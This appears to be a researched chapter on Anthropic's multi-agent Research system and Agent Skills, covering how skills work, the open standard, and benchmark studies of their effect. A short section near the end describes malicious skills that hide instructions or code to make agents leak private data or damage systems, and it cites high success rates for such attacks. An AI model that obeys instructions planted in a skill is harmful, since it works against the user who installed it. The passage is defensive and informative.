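The team didn't publish the underlying scores or say how many tokens each side used. The token counts matter because, in Anthropic's data, agents used about four times as many tokens as ordinary chats and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. According to Anthropic, using several agents helps mainly because together they can use enough tokens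 on a hard problem.

Some of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work. A single agent couldn't have used as many, because its context window would have filled up. That was a stronger reason to use subagents when the context limit was 200,000 tokens than it is with a million. Still, the account persuaded Willison (2025), who had doubted that running several prompts in parallel was worth the added complexity.

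### From a one-day prototype to a product

Zhang built a first prototype of a multi-agent search system in a day, according to AI Engineer's summary of a reflection he published in June 2025. He said that bringing the system to production was much more complex. Anthropic credits its apps engineering team with getting Research into production, and the account doesn't separate Zhang's contribution from his colleagues'.

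Agents have to be more reliable in production than in a prototype, which only has to work while its developer is watching. A research task can run for a long time, and a tool might fail after dozens of successful steps. Starting again would be expensive and would frustrate the user, so the team saved the agents' progress regularly and built a way to resume from the point of failure. It also told the agents when a tool was failing, and they adapted surprisingly well. When the team released a new version, it kept the old one running and moved traffic across gradually to avoid breaking agents in the middle of a task.

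Failures were also hard to diagnose, because an agent can take a different route each time it gets the same prompt. Users complained that agents missed obvious information, but until the team recorded every step, it couldn't tell whether the cause was a bad query, a poor source or a broken tool.

The team began testing with about 20 realistic questions. That is enough early on, when one change to a prompt might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%, but too few to reliably detect an improvement of a few percentage points. Later, an LLM graded hundreds of answers for accuracy, completeness, choice of sources and sensible tool use. People still caught problems the automated tests missed. Among other things, they noticed that early agents chose websites written to rank highly in search engines over better sources such as academic papers, and the team added advice on source quality to the prompts.

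### Communication between agents since 2025

Research did not resolve Zhang's question about communication. The lead agent had to wait for every subagent in a group to finish before continuing, so one slow search could delay the whole system. It couldn't redirect subagents while they worked, and they couldn't coordinate with one another. The team expected that the benefits of letting agents work without waiting would eventually justify the added difficulty of managing errors and conflicting results.

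In early 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini tried a system with no such waiting. He had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 build a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Over two weeks, they wrote 100,000 lines of code for about $20,000, according to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026).

The agents coordinated through shared files. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small text file with the task's name, and if two agents tried to claim the same one, the version-control software made the second choose another. Each agent then merged its changes with the other agents' and deleted its file. According to Anthropic's published account, Carlini built no other way for them to communicate. This method prevents the duplicated work that occurred in Research, but it suits jobs that divide into many small pieces,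 as a compiler does. It wouldn't let one agent warn another that its whole approach was wrong.

Anthropic and OpenAI released multi-agent tools the week Carlini published the results, and these systems have since grown much larger. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 coordinated hundreds of subagents in its tests, sometimes more than a thousand.

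## Agent Skills, with Mahesh Murag

Mahesh Murag worked on traffic research at the University of California, Berkeley, then on labeled training data at Scale AI. He later managed products at Tecton, a machine-learning infrastructure company, according to AI Engineer's *Mahesh Murag*. At Anthropic, he first worked on MCP. He taught a workshop on it, *Building Agents with Model Context Protocol* (Murag, 2025), at the summit where Zhang gave his solo talk.

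In October 2025, Zhang, Murag and their colleague Keith Lazuka introduced skills in Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. They thanked many others at the company who had supported and built the feature.

With the prototype behind skills, Zhang tried to show that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could do general work. In the remark that Willison reposted, Zhang said skills were "a natural conclusion" once the team realized that it needed only a command line and a file system. With those, an agent can run programs and keep notes, so the instructions for a new job can also be ordinary files. Anthropic later added that Claude Code was good at general office work but often didn't know the procedures for a particular business job.

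### "Don't build agents, build skills instead"

In November 2025, five weeks after the launch, Zhang and Murag (2025) gave a talk at the AI Engineer Code Summit called *Don't Build Agents, Build Skills Instead*. They argued that developers should stop building a separate agent for every field. Zhang, who spoke first, said that Anthropic had once expected each field to need its own agent and tools, but that Claude Code had turned out to be general-purpose. For example, it can produce a financial report by requesting data from another program, saving it in files, analyzing it with Python and writing up the results, without having been designed for finance.

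Zhang said that such an agent lacks expertise. He asked whether the audience would rather have their taxes done by Murag, cast as a mathematical genius with an IQ of 300, or by himself, cast as an experienced tax professional. Zhang would choose the professional every time, because he didn't want anyone working out the 2025 tax code from first principles. According to the excerpts in Jack Ivers's *Stop Building Agents, Build Skills Instead* (2025), he said that agents were "a lot like Mahesh" and that they often lack important context at the start, don't absorb a user's expertise well and don't learn over time.

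The comparison explains the problem better than the solution. A tax professional knows the procedures and has also seen enough returns to notice an unusual one. A skill gives the mathematician the professional's written procedures but not that experience.

Murag described how people were using skills. Some gave Claude general abilities, such as editing office documents. Software companies wrote others for their own products, including Notion for its workspaces and Browserbase for its browser automation tool. Large companies wrote skills about their internal practices, and Murag was most excited that people in finance, recruiting, accounting and law were writing them too. He also said that complex skills would need the same care as software. Developers would have to track versions and dependencies, and test whether an agent opened the right skill and produced good enough output.

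### Inside a skill folder

A skill is a folder with a file named SKILL.md. The file starts with the skill's name and a short description, then gives the instructions. The folder can also hold reference documents, scripts and other files. Agents open this material in stages, which Anthropic calls progressive disclosure.

Suppose a user asks Claude to fill in a PDF form. When the session starts, Claude's context window contains the name and description of every installed skill, including one for PDFs. Claude judges from the description that this skill is relevant and uses a command-line tool to read its SKILL.md. That file mentions a general reference and a guide to forms, and Claude reads only the guide. It then runs a Python script from the skill's folder to list the form's fields, and completes the form. The script's code and the PDF don't have to enter the context window.

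Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026), which credits Zhang, Murag, Lazuka and Ryan Whitehead in its acknowledgments, puts a skill's description at about 50 tokens, its main file at about 500 and its reference files at 2,000 or more. With 200 skills installed, the descriptions take up about 10,000 tokens, and fully opening one skill adds about 2,500. Fully loading all 200 would take about 510,000, more than twice what the context window in Anthropic's 2025 research system could hold. They would fit in a million-token window, but at Sonnet 5.5's price the skills alone would add about $1.02 to each model call before any caching. If the agent opened only one skill, they would add 2.5 cents.

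Real skills are often longer than these figures suggest. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined about 767,000 public skills. The median main file had about 1,200 tokens, and about 60% of the skills consisted of only a main file, so they had no third stage to open. Murag spoke of giving an agent hundreds or thousands of skills, and the descriptions of 1,000 skills would use about 50,000 tokens before the agent began any work.

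### Saved scripts and the difference from MCP

Zhang and his colleagues noticed that Claude kept writing the same Python script to apply Anthropic's styling to slides. They asked it to save the script in a skill. The skill's notes on slide decks now list the company's colors and tell Claude to run the saved script on the presentation.

This saves the output tokens Claude would use to rewrite the program. It also removes a source of variation, because a new script might use a slightly different color or miss a slide. Similarly, a program can sort a list more efficiently and reliably than a model that generates the sorted list token by token.

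Zhang contrasted scripts with conventional tools, whose descriptions are often ambiguous and always occupy the context window. A model that struggles with a tool usually can't change it, but it can read and edit a script. Ivers noted that within days of the talk, Anthropic announced new tool features that addressed several of these drawbacks.

MCP connects an agent to outside tools and data, while a skill contains instructions for using them for a particular purpose. In the shop with the cracked kettle, an MCP server (a program that offers tools through the protocol) could give the agent access to the order database, and a skill could specify which orders qualify for a refund and when to ask an employee. The two overlap, though, because a script in a skill can also contact an outside service directly.

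### The open standard

Within weeks of the launch, developers had written loaders to use skills with OpenAI's Codex and with the code editor Cursor. Anthropic then published the format as an open standard on December 18, 2025, when Microsoft was already using it in VS Code and GitHub, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic takes the fight to OpenAI with enterprise AI tools*.

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic donated the standard to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, which had received MCP the previous December. By then, ChatGPT supported skills, and users had installed them nearly 280 million times, according to Anthropic. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) accepted projects from OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba the same day. Jones explained for the foundation in *Agent Skills* that a steering committee drawn from several companies will guide the standard.

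Murag and David Soria Parra are the two lead maintainers. KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the specification still had no version number at the handover. Anthropic has proposed numbered releases, security guidelines and a formal process for suggesting changes.

The number of published skills depends heavily on how they are counted. Anthropic puts it at one million, but Li and colleagues had counted about two million by spring 2026, removing duplicates only within each source. They rated the average public skill 6.2 out of 12 for quality. Installation counts don't show whether agents opened the skills or did better work with them.

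### Do skills improve results?

Zhang and Murag gave no measurements in their talk, but Li and colleagues have since tested skills on SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks in eight fields. Most of the tasks would take a human specialist between one and four hours. They tested 18 combinations of a model and an agent program, running each task three times with skills and three times without. Automated tests checked whether each result was correct.

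Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. GLM 5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, gained the most, which supports Anthropic's claim that skills can move between models. The gain also varied with the agent program, with Claude Opus 4.7 gaining 18.2 points in Claude Code but 11.1 in OpenHands.

The pattern across fields fits Zhang's tax comparison. Natural science tasks gained 28.8 points, while software engineering gained 11.6 and mathematics 9.7, probably because models learn more about those two fields in training. On one flood-risk task, agents without skills improvised statistical methods. A skill specifying the distribution that US government hydrologists use raised the pass rate from 1.9% to 68.5%.

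Tasks with short or medium-length skills gained about 20 points, but the five tasks with the longest skills gained only 0.7. Skills lowered the average score on 13 of the 87 tasks. In the cases Li and colleagues examined, a skill had led the agent to follow a needlessly heavy procedure, abandon a better approach of its own, or use software it couldn't debug.

The average gain of 16.6 points is probably higher than an ordinary user would see. Li and colleagues took their skills from the top quarter for quality and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Liu, Ji and colleagues also objected, in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), that some of the skills nearly spelled out the solution. For a task about finding flooding days at river stations, the skills supplied the data source, the web address for the flood thresholds and code for counting the days.

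Liu and colleagues gathered 34,198 public skills and made 84 of the tasks progressively more realistic. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Skills available to the agent | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| The task's own skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| The task's own skills, which the agent may choose to open | 51.2% |
| The task's own skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% |
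| A search of the whole collection, including the task's own skills | 40.1% |
| A search of the collection without the task's own skills | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

Most of the benefit disappeared once Claude had to find and choose skills itself. Even when it had only the right ones, it opened all of them in 49% of runs. This is a drawback of progressive disclosure, because an agent that sees only a short description may not open a useful skill. Li and colleagues concluded that finding skills was usually not the problem, but they counted the search as successful if the agent opened any one of the task's skills.

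Two weaker models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse with skills from the general collection than with none. Part of the loss is recoverable. On a separate test, Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude's pass rate rose from 57.7% to 65.5% when Liu and colleagues had it search for skills and adapt them to the task before solving it.

A model that opens a skill may not follow it. Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) tested 500 real skills on about 1,000 tasks in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88 out of 100 for following the instructions, while several cheaper models scored between 57 and 60. The researchers work for Tessl, which runs a skills registry. They derived the tasks from the skills themselves, so the scores are a better measure of how well models follow skills than of how useful the skills are.

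### Skills that models write

In October 2025, Zhang, Lazuka and Murag hoped that agents would eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. Claude could already write skills with Anthropic's skill-creator, which is itself a skill. Li and colleagues had a model use skill-creator to write skills for each task, then had a fresh session attempt the task. In all three combinations they tried, the pass rate was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than without skills.

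Bad instructions were only part of the cause. In 10 of 12 examined runs of OpenAI's and Google's agent programs, the agent never opened the new skills. In Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes took effort away from the task.

According to O'Reilly, one engineer objected that this resembles asking a model to think harder before it starts, whereas capable teams build skills from real work. The objection is sound and consistent with Anthropic's own guidance, in which Zhang and his co-authors advised users to work through a task with Claude first and then have it record what succeeded and what went wrong.

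Other studies also found little value in first drafts of model-written skills. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) found no significant gain on 56 data-science tasks with nine model configurations, though it put the skills directly in the prompt. In finance, *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) found almost no gain from model-written skills and a large gain from curated skills, especially those with tested programs for the calculations. Results are much better when a system repeatedly revises the draft, as in *Skill∞* (2026). The table gives pass rates for SkillsBench tasks and mean scores for finance.

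| Test | No skills | Model's first draft | Curated skills | Revised by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% | not tested |
| *Skill∞* | 45.5% | 42.9% | 56.4% | 60.7% |
| *Knowledge or Calculator?* | 0.366 | 0.371 | 0.528 | not tested |

*SkillAlchemy* (2026), another automatic method, had a much smaller lead over human-curated skills, at 1.5 points. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, concludes that collections that properly check new skills usually beat those that accept whatever an agent proposes.

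*Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) used skills for a purpose close to that of Zhang's old Auto-distill-GPT. A strong model solved a set of tasks, a service turned its verified successes into skills, and three weaker models then attempted the same tasks with those skills. Their pass rates rose by 4.5 to 18.8 points. Unlike Zhang's library, this method doesn't change the weaker model's weights. It gives the model files a person can read and correct. The researchers work for Zep, which sells the service. Their main tests didn't show whether the skills helped on new tasks.

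### A step towards continuous learning

Near the end of the talk, Zhang said the team had designed skills as "a concrete step towards continuous learning". Because the format is standard, a later version of Claude can use whatever an earlier one wrote down. Claude can also revise a skill or drop it when it becomes obsolete. For information that changes daily, this works better than retraining. The goal was for Claude to be much better on its 30th day with a user than on its first. Zhang limited the claim to procedural knowledge of how to do particular tasks. A skill is not a complete memory of a user or of past events.

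*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea. Agents were given 100 related tasks in each of five fields, with feedback after every task and the chance to write or revise skills. In 14 of 15 combinations of model and field, agents did better when they worked through the tasks in order than when they did each one separately.

The skills may not have caused the improvement. Guan and colleagues also tried keeping the earlier work and feedback in the context window without writing skills, for two models and three fields. The average score was about 0.57 with either method, compared with 0.47 when tasks were done separately. Skills did better where a procedure recurred or the output had to follow a strict format, while plain context was often better for open-ended work.

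That is weaker support than Zhang's claim needs, but the study left out the main practical advantage of a skill, which is that a colleague can install the file months later, whereas a context window fills up and lasts only one session. These studies did not test whether an agent gets steadily better over 30 days of ordinary work.

### Untrusted skills

A skill can contain instructions and code, so a malicious one could make an agent send private data to a stranger or damage the computer it runs on. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources. Before installing one from a less trusted source, it advises them to read all its files, check what other software its code depends on, and look for anything that connects to an unknown network address.

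Chalef and colleagues cite a study that found 157 malicious skills among 98,380 public ones, or about one in 630. They also cite tests in which harmful instructions hidden in skill files succeeded up to 80% of the time against leading models. The proportion of malicious skills is small, but installing dozens from public collections increases the chance of getting one.

Anthropic's advice is practical for a single page of instructions but much harder to follow for the RNA-sequencing skill of more than 2,500 lines that Anthropic cites as a complex example. The advice also assumes that the user can read code, which many of the accountants and recruiters Murag was pleased to see using skills presumably can't.

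### The title and the 2024 essay

Despite its wording, the slogan "Don't build agents" mostly extends the preference for simplicity in "Building effective agents". When Zhang and Schluntz wrote that essay, a developer who wanted an agent usually had to assemble the loop and its tools. By late 2025, Anthropic offered a ready-made agent in its Claude Agent SDK, a software kit for developers. Adding a folder of instructions to that agent is simpler than building and maintaining a separate agent for each field.

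The essay treated an agent as the last resort, but in the talk Zhang and Murag started with an agent and considered what it needed to know. They did not return to Zhang's earlier question of whether a task is valuable enough to justify an agent's cost.

Some of the complexity has also moved into the skills. Murag expected some to take weeks or months to build, and the RNA-sequencing skill coordinates several analysis programs in sequence, much as a workflow does. In a workflow, though, code enforces the sequence. The code in the shop's prompt chain checks the order number every time. A refund skill can include the same check as a script, but the agent has to open the skill and run it.
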